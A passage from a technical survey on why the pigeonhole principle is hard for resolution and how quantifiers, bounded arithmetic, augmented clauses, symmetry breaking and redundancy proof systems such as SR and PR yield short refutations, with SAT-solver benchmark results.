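| Show that no two pigeons share a hole | every pair of pigeons, hole and level | 19,285 |
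| Apply the induction hypothesis | every level | 19 |

The proof uses the induction hypothesis for R′, not R, so the statement it proves by induction must cover every relation. But first-order logic quantifies only over objects. A theory of arithmetic can get around this by coding each placement of pigeons as a single large number, so that "for every placement" becomes "for every number". A proof in such a theory could also count the pigeons in the first j holes, as Buss's propositional proof does.

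The short proof therefore needs quantifiers, a principle of induction, and some way to treat placements or their sizes as objects. Only the quantifiers are part of first-order logic, although people often credit all three to it.

### Quantifiers without induction

Quantifiers alone are not enough to prove the pigeonhole principle. The claim that a function f never takes the same value twice and never takes the value c is false on every finite domain, because on n objects f would have to fit n pigeons into n−1 holes. But the claim is true of the natural numbers, with f(x) = x+1 and c = 0. A first-order refutation of the claim would apply to every domain, including this infinite one, so none exists.

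A theorem that Søren Riis proved in 2001 connects such infinite models to proof size. *Parameterized Proof Complexity and W[1]* (2012) states it for the standard translation, which turns a first-order sentence into one CNF formula for each domain size n, satisfiable exactly when the sentence has a model with n elements. If the sentence has no finite models, the formulas have tree-like resolution refutations of size polynomial in n, unless the sentence has an infinite model, in which case the size must grow exponentially in n. *Degree profiles of uniform polynomial consequences* (Riis, 2026) adds that no algorithm can always tell which case applies.

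One half of the theorem holds because a sentence with no models of any size has a single first-order refutation, and substituting the elements of a domain into that refutation gives a short refutation for each n. If the sentence has an infinite model, every refutation has to use the fact that the domain is finite.

However, an infinite model does not always make a formula hard for CDCL. For example, the integers are an infinite model of the claim that an ordered set has no smallest element. The formula for that claim has short refutations in general resolution but not in tree-like resolution. Riis reports that a version of the dichotomy holds for general resolution if each sentence is given a predicate that selects which elements count as its domain.

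*A Finite-Model-Theoretic View on Propositional Proof Complexity* (Grädel, Grohe and colleagues, 2018) shows a related division between recursion and counting. Bounded-width resolution has the same expressive power as a logic with existential quantifiers and recursive definitions. Bounded-degree polynomial calculus over the rational numbers corresponds to a logic with recursion and counting. These results concern which problems can be expressed and solved through such refutations. They do not give a short refutation of the pigeonhole clauses, which still need polynomials of high degree.

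### Giving a first-order prover a fixed n

Fixing n at 20 makes the domain finite, so a first-order prover can now refute the two quantified conditions. The usual method is grounding, which replaces each quantified statement with all its instances. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) uses the pigeonhole principle as an example of this translation. "For every pigeon" becomes 21 statements, and "there is a hole" becomes an "or" of 20 variables. The result is 21 "some hole" clauses and 4,200 "not both" clauses, which are exactly PHP(20). A SAT solver given these clauses has the same problem to solve as before, so Haken's bound still applies.

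A prover can also resolve quantified clauses directly, so that one line stands for many ordinary clauses. The possible gain depends on the number of variables in a line. Suppose a refutation has L lines with at most k variables each, and no function symbols. Each variable has at most n+1 possible values, so writing out all the instances gives a refutation with at most L·(n+1)ᵏ ordinary clauses. By Haken's theorem, that refutation has at least 2^((n+1)/21) clauses, so L must grow exponentially with n if k stays fixed. A short quantified refutation would need lines in which the number of different pigeons and holes grows almost in proportion to n.

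In *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I*, Dixon, Ginsberg and Parkes (2011) expected quantified clauses to give short pigeonhole proofs, because quantifying over pigeons resembles using their symmetry. They knew of no published proof that this works, and they tried to construct one but failed.

A more dependable advantage of quantified clauses is that they make the input smaller. A clause with three variables has d³ instances over a domain of d objects. Dixon and colleagues give an example from a logistics problem. With 100 locations and 100 points in time, a single fact about an object's location appears in a million instances of one axiom. A solver that works on the quantified axiom can skip most of these instances when it looks for consequences of that fact. This reduces the computation in each step of the search but does not shorten the proof.

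### Induction without counting

Bounded arithmetic is a family of theories with quantifiers and induction but a limited ability to form large numbers. They allow induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit upper limits, such as ∀x ≤ n. The basic theory, IΔ₀(R), has addition, multiplication and a relation symbol R. The theory assumes nothing about R, so anything it proves about R is true of every relation.

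In 1985 Jeff Paris and Alex Wilkie introduced a translation from proofs in such theories to propositional proofs. For each fixed n, it works as follows:

- R(i,j) becomes the propositional variable p(i,j), and a purely numerical statement such as 3 ≤ 5 becomes "true" or "false".
- "For every x up to n" becomes an "and" of n formulas, and "there is an x up to n" becomes an "or" of n formulas.
- An induction on a formula φ becomes the chain φ(1), φ(1) → φ(2), φ(2) → φ(3), and so on up to φ(n).

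A proof in IΔ₀(R) has a fixed number of lines, and each line translates into polynomially many propositional formulas. The nesting of its quantifiers does not depend on n either, so the formulas have a fixed depth. The proof thus gives a polynomial-size Frege proof of bounded depth for each n. Skelley and Thapen carry out a similar expansion by hand in *A resolution lower bound for a principle capturing the hardness of depth-1*. Their first-order argument is a short induction over levels, and the propositional version repeats the induction step for every value of a variable at every level.

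Ajtai's 1988 lower bound rules out polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle in bounded-depth Frege systems. The translation would turn a proof of the principle for R in the arithmetic theory IΔ₀(R) into proofs of this kind, so IΔ₀(R) cannot prove it.

The induction proof fails in IΔ₀(R) because it needs a different relation at every level. The theory can define R′ from R, and R″ from R′, but each definition, written out in terms of R, is three times as long as the last, and induction requires a single formula for all levels. Coding the placement as a number would avoid the problem, but the code for n pigeons is roughly as large as nⁿ, and the theory cannot prove that numbers that large always exist. Adding an axiom that 2ⁿ exists for every n makes the proof work.

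Another way to repair the induction proof is to make placements objects of the theory. In 1975 Stephen Cook had already linked a theory of polynomial-time functions to extended Frege systems by a translation of this kind. In that theory, a placement is a string of n(n+1) bits, and a polynomial-time function computes R′ from R. The induction proof then works, and it translates into a proof much like Cook's short one.

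Ajtai's theorem concerns an arbitrary relation R, so it does not rule out a proof of the pigeonhole principle in weak arithmetic for particular relations that the theory can define and prove facts about.

#### Twice as many pigeons as holes

The weak pigeonhole principle, which says that 2n pigeons do not fit into n holes, needs much less. Paris, Wilkie and Alan Woods showed in 1988 that bounded arithmetic can prove it with one extra axiom, which says that n^(log n), a much smaller number than 2ⁿ, exists for every n.

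The difference between the two principles shows up when we apply a supposed placement repeatedly. If 2n pigeons fit into n holes, then so do 4n. We split the 4n pigeons into two groups of 2n, send each group into its own set of n places, and then send those 2n places into the n holes. Each round doubles the number of pigeons, so about log n rounds fit n² pigeons into n holes. One pigeon's route is a list of about log n hole numbers, which a single number of size about n^(log n) can code.

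If only n+1 pigeons fit into n holes, each round adds one pigeon, so it takes n rounds to reach 2n. The code for a route can then be as large as nⁿ, so the exact principle gives no similar shortcut.

A matching result holds for propositional proofs. Skelley and Thapen describe Res(log), a version of resolution whose clauses may contain conjunctions, each with a number of literals at most logarithmic in the length of the proof. The Paris-Wilkie translation links it to T₂², the second in an infinite sequence of theories T₂¹, T₂², T₂³, … that allow induction for increasingly complex formulas. The weak principle has refutations of quasipolynomial size in Res(log), but it needs exponential size if the conjunctions are limited to ε log n / log log n literals, for a certain small constant ε. The exact principle has no refutations of quasipolynomial size even in Res(log).

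#### Adding a partial ability to count

A weak theory may be unable to prove the pigeonhole principle even when some facts about counting are added as axioms. Ken (2026), in *A note on the independence of the injective pigeonhole principle*, studied the theory T₂¹(R) with an added counting principle. Suppose n objects are placed, one to a cell, in a table whose rows have d cells each. If every row is either full or empty, then d must divide n. The added axioms state this for every d, and they apply to R and to relations that can be defined simply enough from R.

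Ken proved that the theory, even with these axioms, cannot prove that n+1 pigeons do not fit into n holes. The proof translates the theory into a propositional system and shows that the principle has no quasipolynomial-size derivation in that system.

It follows that T₂¹(R) cannot prove the pigeonhole principle even with the added axiom that no such relation is a bijection between two sets of different sizes. The principle also covers placements that leave some holes empty, which the axiom does not. Empty holes cause the same difficulty for polynomial calculus.

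### What Dixon and Ginsberg's comparison found

In a three-part series, Heidi Dixon, Matthew Ginsberg and their colleagues asked which language would let a practical solver use such structure. In *Pigeonhole problems* (2004), Ginsberg describes the problem as "all about" counting, which is awkward to express in clauses.

In *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability II*, Dixon, Ginsberg and colleagues (2011) compared six representations on three kinds of problem: the pigeonhole formula, contradictory systems of equations modulo 2, and clique-coloring problems. A clique-coloring problem encodes the claim that some graph containing n+1 mutually connected nodes can be colored with n colors, without specifying which nodes these are.

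| Representation | Pigeonhole proofs | Parity proofs | Clique-coloring proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clauses | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| "At least k of these literals are true" | polynomial | unknown | exponential |
| The same with weights on the literals | polynomial | unknown | exponential |
| Ordinary clauses with symmetry rules | exponential in general | exponential | exponential in general |
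| Quantified clauses | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Clauses with symmetry groups | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

Symmetry rules allow short proofs for the textbook pigeonhole formula, but small changes to the clauses easily defeat the rules. Their entries reflect this weakness.

#### A richer language needs new inferences

The first paper in the series shows that changing the language is not enough. Its solver PBCHAFF, a version of the CDCL solver zChaff, works with inequalities. But when it starts from ordinary clauses, its basic inference rule can only reproduce resolution, so it performed about as well as zChaff on the pigeonhole formula.

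PBCHAFF then preprocesses the formula with a technique called strengthening. For example, given a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1, setting a to 0 forces b and c to be 1, so b + c exceeds its required value by 1. The solver can then replace the third inequality with a + b + c ≥ 2. If a, b and c mean that pigeons A, B and C are not in a certain hole, the new inequality means that at most one of the three is in that hole, which is the same limit that cutting planes derives by rounding.

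On the 11-hole instance, zChaff took 339 seconds and explored 126,962 search nodes. It did not finish the next instance within 1,000 seconds. With strengthening, PBCHAFF spent 95 seconds preprocessing the 50-hole instance and then solved it by exploring 95 nodes.

#### Clauses with symmetry groups

The second paper introduces augmented clauses, each of which is an ordinary clause c together with a group G of permutations of the literals. An augmented clause stands for every clause that a permutation in G can produce from c. If G contains all ways of exchanging pigeons with one another and holes with one another, the pigeonhole formula needs only two augmented clauses, one requiring pigeon 1 to have a hole and one forbidding pigeons 1 and 2 from both being in hole 1.

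A universally quantified clause over a finite domain is a special case of an augmented clause, because permuting the objects in the domain produces its instances. But a permutation always maps two different pigeons to two different pigeons, whereas two quantified variables may refer to the same pigeon. Augmented clauses can also express parity conditions, using permutations that flip the signs of an even number of variables.

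The paper's example with four pigeons and three holes begins like the CDCL run on PHP(3) described earlier. The solver puts A in hole 1 and B in hole 2, reaches a conflict, and learns ¬b2 ∨ c1 ∨ d1. Exchanging holes 2 and 3 in this clause gives ¬b3 ∨ c1 ∨ d1 without further search. Since B must have a hole, the two clauses give b1 ∨ c1 ∨ d1, and therefore ¬a1. With augmented clauses, ¬a1 stands for the claim that no pigeon is in any hole, so the refutation is complete without a separate search for A in hole 2.

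The symmetry applies to original and learned clauses but not to the solver's decisions. If the solver decides to put A in hole 1, it cannot conclude "by symmetry" that B is in hole 2.

Dixon and colleagues proved that augmented clauses give polynomial-size refutations of the pigeonhole formula. Their procedure produces such a refutation whatever choices the solver makes, as long as each decision makes a positive literal true in a clause that is not yet satisfied. The solver therefore does not have to search for a short proof among many long ones.

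*Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability III* (Dixon, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2011) tested the method in a solver named ZAP. On the pigeonhole formula with n pigeons, ZAP's running time grew roughly as n^8.1, and it searched exactly n² − 3n + 1 nodes, or 131 nodes for 13 pigeons. The number of nodes that zChaff searched grew exponentially. ZAP's running time on clique-coloring problems also appeared to be polynomial, and Dixon and colleagues knew of no other system for which this was true.

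ZAP does most of its work inside each step. Even deciding whether an augmented clause forces a value is NP-complete, and ZAP relies on algorithms from computational group theory to do it quickly in practice. Turning off either of two techniques for controlling this work made the running time exponential again. ZAP also branches on negative literals, so the theorem about positive decisions does not explain its short searches.

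The person who wrote ZAP's input supplied the symmetry groups along with the clauses, so the results show what a solver can do with these groups but not whether it can discover them itself. ZAP also cannot use induction, so it refutes the formula separately for each number of holes.

### A proof that is too long for first-order logic

First-order logic has its own statements with short proofs in a richer language and impossibly long ones without it. The philosopher George Boolos published a famous example in 1987. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested automated provers on it. With the number 1 as the starting object and "+1" as the successor function, Boolos's five axioms are:

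1. f(x,1) = 2
2. f(1,y+1) = f(1,y) + 2
3. f(x+1,y+1) = f(x, f(x+1,y))
4. d(1)
5. if d(x), then d(x+1)

The conclusion is d(f(5,5)). The obvious way to prove it is to calculate f(5,5), start from d(1) and apply axiom 5 until we reach that number, but f grows extremely fast. The axioms give f(1,5) = 10, f(2,5) = 32 and f(3,5) = 2^65536. The value of f(4,4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, and f(5,5) is larger still. Boolos showed that a first-order proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to f(5,5), far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

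Second-order logic can also quantify over sets, which makes a short proof possible. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains x+1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set, and let P(x) be the set of all y for which f(x,y) is in N.

The set P(1) is inductive by the first two axioms. If P(x) is inductive, then so is P(x+1). P(x+1) contains 1 because f(x+1,1) = 2. If P(x+1) contains y, then f(x+1,y) is in N and therefore in the inductive set P(x). So f(x, f(x+1,y)) is in N. This equals f(x+1,y+1) by axiom 3, so P(x+1) also contains y+1. Applying this step four times shows that P(5) is inductive. It therefore contains 5, which means that f(5,5) is in N. The objects with property d also form an inductive set, so this proves d(f(5,5)) without calculating f(5,5).

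#### What lemmas save

A lemma is a statement that we prove once and then use repeatedly. Logicians call its use a cut. Without lemmas, proving d(1,048,577) from axioms 4 and 5 takes 1,048,576 applications of axiom 5. But two applications of axiom 5 show that d(x) implies d(x+2), and two applications of that lemma show that d(x) implies d(x+4). The 20th such lemma lets us go from 1 to 1,048,577 in a single step.

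When a lemma is this simple, an ordinary first-order prover can derive it as a clause. Lemmas with more deeply nested quantifiers can shorten proofs much more. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed in 1979 that removing lemmas from a first-order proof can make its length grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the size of the original proof.

Even this saving is too small for Boolos's example. Any first-order proof short enough to write down could be converted into a lemma-free proof whose length is at most a tower of exponentials that is itself short enough to write down, and f(5,5) is much larger than any such tower.

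#### Can a prover find the short proof?

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which can quantify over sets and functions. Current provers could not solve it without help. When the researchers added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for the condition that f(x,y) is in N, several provers found a short proof. They discovered the necessary lemmas themselves, including the step from P(x) to P(x+1).

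A single combined definition was also enough. When the researchers supplied only the statement that a relation with this definition exists, the prover E found a refutation in a few milliseconds. They said the remaining obstacle to full automation is constructing the definition, much as choosing definitions is the obstacle in extended resolution.

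## How much does exploiting symmetry help?

The solver ZAP refuted the pigeonhole formula in polynomial time, but a person had to specify which pigeons and holes were interchangeable. Other tools detect these symmetries from the clauses. For PHP(n), the symmetry is enough for a short refutation without counting pigeons or introducing new variables.

### Interchangeable pigeons and holes

A symmetry of a CNF formula is a permutation of its literals that turns the formula into itself. If it sends x to y, it must also send ¬x to ¬y. In PHP(2), exchanging holes 1 and 2 means exchanging a1 with a2, b1 with b2, and c1 with c2. Clauses 1 to 3 then contain the same literals as before, while clauses 4 to 6 swap with clauses 7 to 9. Exchanging pigeons A and B also rearranges the clauses without changing the formula.

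PHP(n) has (n+1)!·n! symmetries, because any reordering of the pigeons can be combined with any reordering of the holes. That is 12 for two holes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for ten. A literal's orbit is the set of literals that the symmetries can map it to. All n(n+1) positive literals of PHP(n) are in one orbit, so whatever is true of pigeon 1 in hole 1 is true of every pigeon in every hole.

To find the symmetries, a tool turns the formula into a graph. *Symmetry in SAT* (Devriendt, 2018) describes the usual construction, which has a node for every literal and every clause. Edges join each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. The graph for PHP(10) has 781 nodes and 1,320 edges. A symmetry of the formula permutes the literal nodes among themselves and the clause nodes among themselves while preserving all the edges. Such a permutation is an automorphism of the graph, and programs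 such as Saucy, nauty and bliss search for them. Devriendt notes that no polynomial-time algorithm for finding them is known.

These programs return a few symmetries, called generators, instead of listing them all. Applying the generators one after another produces the rest. For PHP(10), ten exchanges of neighboring pigeons and nine exchanges of neighboring holes generate all 1.4 × 10¹⁴ symmetries.

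### Breaking symmetry with ordering constraints

In 1996 Crawford and colleagues proposed a general way to use the symmetries. Put the variables in a fixed order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and read each assignment as a string of zeros and ones. The symmetries divide the assignments into classes, and it is enough to search the smallest string in each class. So for each symmetry σ, the method adds clauses which express that the assignment is no larger than its image:

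- x₁ ≤ σ(x₁);
- if x₁ = σ(x₁), then x₂ ≤ σ(x₂);
- if both pairs are equal, then x₃ ≤ σ(x₃), and so on.

Researchers call these lex-leader constraints, after the lexicographic order of the strings. With one constraint for every symmetry, exactly one assignment in each class satisfies them all, but ten holes would require more than 10¹⁴ constraints. Shatter, a tool from 2003, adds constraints only for the generators. This never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because the smallest string in each class satisfies every such constraint, but larger strings in the same class may satisfy them too.

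How many survive depends on the generators and the variable order. Suppose three holes contain three different sets of pigeons, which can be arranged in six ways. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the strings of values for the three holes.

| Generators | Order of the variables | Constraints | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| exchange holes 1 and 2; exchange holes 2 and 3 | r₁, r₂, r₃ | r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃ | 1 |
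| exchange holes 1 and 2; exchange holes 1 and 3 | r₁, r₂, r₃ | r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₁ ≤ r₃ | 2 |
| exchange holes 1 and 2; exchange holes 2 and 3 | r₁, r₃, r₂ | r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₃ ≤ r₂ | 2 |

Either pair of exchanges generates all six reorderings, but only the pair in the first row of the table sorts the holes completely. The gap grows quickly with the number of holes. With ten holes, the generators that exchange hole 1 with each of the others leave 9! = 362,880 arrangements instead of one.

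With the right generators and variable order, constraints of total size about n² completely break the interchangeability of the pigeons. But an automorphism program does not choose its generators to suit the variable order. Devriendt reran Shatter on the pigeonhole formula and got only modest gains, although the results in the original Shatter paper looked better.

BreakID, a tool that Devriendt and colleagues published in 2016, looks for this structure directly. It searches the generators for two that swap neighboring rows in a table of variables, which gives it a table with three rows. It then applies the other generators to these rows to find candidates for further rows, and checks whether swapping a candidate with a known row is a symmetry of the formula. Once it has the table, it can choose generators and a variable order to match. *Satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) describes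 a newer tool of the same name that spends less time on detection and recognizes more kinds of structure, including the combined row and column symmetry of the pigeonhole formula.

### Orbitopal fixing

Lex-leader constraints can make a formula much larger, and their clauses can interfere with the solver's learning. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, adapted a method from integer programming that adds only unit clauses, each of which has a single literal and so fixes a variable.

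The method needs a table of literals with two properties. Swapping any two rows must be a symmetry of the formula, and the literals of each column must form a clause and occur in no other clause. In PHP(n), the rows are the holes and the columns are the pigeons. Each column is a "some hole" clause, and its literals occur nowhere else because the "not both" clauses contain only negated variables. The second property lets us assume that each pigeon is in exactly one hole, since removing a pigeon from all but one of its holes cannot make any clause false.

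The first step rules out pigeon 1 in hole 1. Suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula and puts pigeon 1 in hole 1. Exchange the contents of holes 1 and 2, and then set p(1,1) to false and p(1,2) to true. The second adjustment matters only if pigeon 1 was in both holes. The new assignment still satisfies every clause:

- Pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and every other pigeon still has a hole.
- Hole 1 contains only what hole 2 used to contain, so it has at most one pigeon.
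- Hole 2 contains what hole 1 used to contain. Pigeon 1 was there, so no other pigeon was.

If the formula has a solution, it therefore has one in which pigeon 1 is not in hole 1, so the tool can add ¬p(1,1). Exchanging holes 2 and 3 rules out hole 2 in the same way, and so on until only hole n is left for pigeon 1. For pigeon 2, the same steps rule out holes 1 to n−2. They cannot rule out hole n−1, because that would require exchanging it with hole n, which would move pigeon 1. Each later pigeon loses one hole fewer than the one before.

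For five pigeons and four holes, this adds seven unit clauses:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole 1 | no | no | no | open | open |
| Hole 2 | no | no | open | open | open |
| Hole 3 | no | open | open | open | open |
| Hole 4 | yes | open | open | open | open |

Unit propagation then completes the proof. A is in hole 4, so nobody else is. That leaves only hole 3 for B, and then only hole 2 for C. D and E both have only hole 1 left, so the solver reaches a contradiction without making any decisions. The same happens for every n after adding n(n−1)/2 + 1 clauses, or 191 for 20 holes.

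#### Gains and losses on other formulas

Anders and colleagues built orbitopal fixing into Satsuma, along with two simpler rules. The first makes one literal of a clause true when all the clause's literals are in the same orbit. The second fixes a literal when a symmetry sends it to its negation. They ran CaDiCaL with a limit of 5,000 seconds on 5,344 formulas from the SAT competitions of 2002 to 2021, 386 from the 2025 competition, and 137 highly symmetric formulas from research papers, including pigeonhole formulas. The table gives average running times in seconds, including preprocessing.

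| Formulas | CaDiCaL alone | With the three fixing rules | With lex-leader constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions 2002–2021 | 1,607.8 | 1,504.5 | 1,472.4 |
| Competition 2025 | 1,882.9 | 1,694.3 | 1,593.7 |
| Highly symmetric | 3,138.6 | 1,250.0 | 1,486.6 |

The fixing rules cut the average by 60 percent on the highly symmetric formulas, but only by 6 and 10 percent on the two competition sets. The gains there come from a minority of formulas where exploiting symmetry helps greatly. In the older set, CaDiCaL alone ran out of time on 67 formulas that took about a second with fixing.

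On satisfiable formulas, symmetry breaking made CaDiCaL slower. A solver needs only one solution, and the added constraints may exclude the one it was about to find. The slowdown was largest with lex-leader constraints and smaller with the fixing rules, but it was similar enough across settings that Anders and colleagues attribute most of it to Satsuma's general simplification of the formula rather than to the symmetry clauses. Lex-leader constraints still worked best on unsatisfiable competition formulas.

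Exploiting symmetry does not always hurt performance on satisfiable formulas, though. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists BreakID combined with the solver Kissat in second place on that year's satisfiable main-track formulas, with 152 solved to the winner's 153.

### Proofs that assume something without loss of generality

A symmetry-breaking clause need not follow from the formula. With four pigeons and four holes, some solutions put pigeon 1 in hole 1, so the symmetry-breaking clause ¬p(1,1) does not follow from the original clauses, and a checker for resolution proofs would reject it. This matters in practice because main-track solvers in the SAT Competition must output a checkable proof whenever they report "unsatisfiable", according to the competition's *Output Format* page.

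The proof systems that solve this problem accept a clause C if it is redundant, meaning that adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deciding whether an arbitrary clause is redundant is as hard as satisfiability itself, so each step must come with a witness that a checker can verify quickly. The witness τ is a substitution, which may set variables to true or false or replace them with other literals. Let F be the current set of clauses and α the assignment that makes C false. The witness must make C true, and unit propagation must be able to derive every clause of F, as changed by τ, from F with α filled in. Applying τ then changes any solution of F that violates C into a solution of both F and C.

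The systems differ in what the witness may do.

| System | Changes the witness may make |
|---|---|
| RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) | flip one variable of C |
| SPR (subset propagation redundancy) | change any of the variables of C, and no others |
| PR (propagation redundancy) | set any variables to true or false |
| SR (substitution redundancy) | also replace variables by other literals |

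The step that ruled out pigeon 1 in hole 1 is an SR step whose witness swaps holes 1 and 2. Orbitopal fixing produces such a step for each unit clause. When CaDiCaL reaches a contradiction, its proof comes after the SR steps, and together they refute the original formula.

Lex-leader constraints need more elaborate rules, and checking them used to be slow. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) speeds up this checking for Satsuma. For a symmetry that moves k of a formula's n variables, checking now takes time proportional to n, whereas the previous method took time of order n² + nk².

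#### Short pigeonhole proofs without new variables

All of these systems are exactly as strong as extended resolution if a proof may introduce new variables. In *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, Buss and Thapen (2021) asked how strong they are when a proof may use only the original variables. Short refutations still exist for the pigeonhole formula and many other standard hard examples, which Buss and Thapen call surprising because a clause in the original variables cannot express much.

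Their simplest refutation exchanges pigeons rather than holes. It begins by adding the clause

¬p(2,1) ∨ p(1,1),

which means that if pigeon 2 is in hole 1, then so is pigeon 1. If a solution violates this clause, pigeon 2 is in hole 1 and pigeon 1 is not, and exchanging the two pigeons repairs it. Resolving the new clause with the "not both" clause ¬p(1,1) ∨ ¬p(2,1) gives ¬p(2,1). The proof deletes the added clause and does the same for pigeons 3 to n+1, which reserves hole 1 for pigeon 1. Removing hole 1 from the other pigeons' "some hole" clauses then leaves n pigeons and n−1 holes, and the argument starts again.

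Not counting deletions, the whole refutation has 3n(n+1)/2 − 1 steps. For 20 holes, that is 629 steps, compared with 170,660 lines in Cook's proof, although each symmetry step must also include its witness.

Haken's theorem implies that a single symmetry step can save exponentially many resolution steps. Suppose resolution could derive ¬p(2,1) from PHP(n) in L steps. Renaming the holes would give L-step derivations of ¬p(2,2), ¬p(2,3) and so on. Resolving all n of these clauses with pigeon 2's "some hole" clause would refute the formula in about nL steps. By Haken's theorem, any resolution refutation of PHP(n) is exponentially long, so L must be exponential in n. The redundancy proof derives ¬p(2,1) in two steps because it uses a symmetry of the whole formula, while a resolution step uses only two clauses.

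Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere had already proved that even SPR has polynomial-size refutations of the pigeonhole formula that use no new variables. An SPR witness may change only variables that occur in the added clause. If the witness exchanges two holes, the clause must therefore contain every pigeon's variables for both holes. Resolution steps then shorten the clause.

#### How the systems compare

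When proofs can't introduce new variables, the relative strength of RAT, SPR and PR depends heavily on whether they can delete clauses. Deletion helps because a repair has to preserve every clause still present, so having fewer clauses allows more steps. Buss and Thapen proved that with deletion, all three systems can simulate one another. Without deletion, RAT needs exponentially long refutations of the binary pigeonhole formula, which writes each pigeon's hole number in bits, while SPR has short ones.

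Yolcu (2024), in *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs*, found a similar division in another system. A solver can repair a set-blocked clause by flipping several of its literals at once, under a syntactic condition that needs no unit propagation. Resolution with these clauses has polynomial-size refutations of the ordinary pigeonhole formula, but the binary version requires size 2^(Ω(n)). Yolcu also constructed formulas that have short RAT proofs but require exponentially long ones with set-blocked clauses. Nobody has proved comparable lower bounds for SPR, and Buss and Thapen leave open whether any of the systems without new variables can simulate extended resolution.

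A witness does not have to be a symmetry of the formula. The mutilated chessboard has only four symmetries, including the identity, so exchanging rows or columns does not help. But wherever two horizontal dominoes cover a two-by-two block, two vertical ones could cover it instead, and a proof may use such local replacements. In *Conditional Autarkies*, Bonacina, Bonet and colleagues (2026) proved that set-blocked clauses give efficient refutations of both the mutilated chessboard and a relativized version of the pigeonhole principle, without new variables or deletion.

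These theorems establish that short proofs exist, but finding them is harder. Solvers that search for redundant clauses have found short pigeonhole proofs automatically, but Buss and Thapen report that the search appears to take exponential time. Yolcu adds that such solvers do worse than CDCL on other classes of formulas.

### Symmetry at the 2026 SAT Competition

Static symmetry breaking avoids this search problem by changing only the CDCL solver's input. A July 2026 version of Satsuma, described in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026), does this in several rounds. In each round, it adds only clauses with one or two literals, uses them to simplify the formula, and then looks for symmetries in the result. The simplified formula can have symmetries that the earlier one lacked.

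They measured the effect with PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted at twice the time limit. As a preprocessor for CaDiCaL, the new version improved this score by 22 percent on the 2025 competition formulas and by 12 percent on the set from 2002 to 2021. It also did substantially better than lex-leader constraints and orbitopal fixing.

The combination satsuma-iter+kissat, which runs iterative symmetry breaking before Kissat, won the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition. It solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The group's own solver, Mallob, also used the symmetry breaker Satsuma and won the 32-core parallel track. It solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each, while the runner-up solved 282.

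The totals do not separate Satsuma's contribution from Kissat's, so the 22 percent improvement over CaDiCaL alone is better evidence of what symmetry adds. But the win means that symmetry breaking now saves more time than it takes on a broad mix of competition formulas, not just on puzzles chosen for their symmetry.

### Where symmetry fails

Symmetry detection works on the clauses, so its results depend on the encoding. In the binary encoding, exchanging two holes changes the meaning of several bits at once, but a symmetry has to map each literal to a single literal. The only reorderings of the holes that remain symmetries are therefore those produced by flipping or reordering the bits. With 16 holes, that is 384 of the roughly 2.1 × 10¹³ reorderings. The pigeons are still interchangeable, but the exchanges of two holes that orbitopal fixing relies on are no longer symmetries.

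Simplifying a formula can hide its symmetries too. Schreiber and colleagues found that Kissat's preprocessing, especially variable elimination, can interfere with Satsuma, so Mallob runs Satsuma first. In 2018 Devriendt cited the pigeonhole formula as a sign that detecting symmetry in clauses was "not a solved problem", and noted that many papers assumed the user would supply the symmetries.

A formula can have all the symmetries a method needs but fail the method's other conditions. Suppose we add clauses requiring every hole to contain a pigeon. The formula keeps all of its (n+1)!·n! symmetries, but p(i,j) now occurs in two clauses, the one for pigeon i and the one for hole j. Orbitopal fixing no longer applies, because it requires the literals of each column to occur in only one clause.

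How much irregularities in the problem itself reduce the benefit of symmetry depends on their pattern. Suppose that pigeon i may not use hole i, for every i up to n. Exchanging two holes is then a symmetry only if we also exchange the two pigeons with the same numbers. Pigeon n+1 has no forbidden hole, so we can put it in hole n without loss of generality. This leaves the same problem with one fewer hole, and repeating the step refutes the formula.

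If each pigeon instead gets a few randomly chosen holes, there is almost no symmetry to break, but the shortest resolution proofs are still exponentially long. Buss and Thapen list these sparse versions among the formulas that might separate SPR without new variables from Frege systems, though they think it plausible that short SPR proofs exist. The cutting-planes refutation doesn't use symmetry and stays short whichever holes each pigeon may use.

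## Can a solver find the counting argument by itself?

The cutting-planes refutation of PHP(n) needs only about n³/2 steps, but the people who published it already knew the counting argument. A solver starts with only the clauses and has to search for a proof. Some solvers now refute large pigeonhole formulas without help from the user, usually because their designers built part of the counting argument into them.

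### Short proofs can be hard to find

A proof system is automatizable if some algorithm efficiently finds proofs in it that are close to the shortest possible. For resolution, such an algorithm would take any unsatisfiable formula and output a refutation in time polynomial in the formula's size and the length of its shortest refutation. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

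Their proof converts any formula F with three literals per clause into a second formula G. If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of length polynomial in its size r. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation with fewer than roughly 2^√r lines, and may have none. We could therefore test whether F is satisfiable by running a fast proof-finding algorithm on G for a polynomial amount of time and checking whether it finds a refutation.

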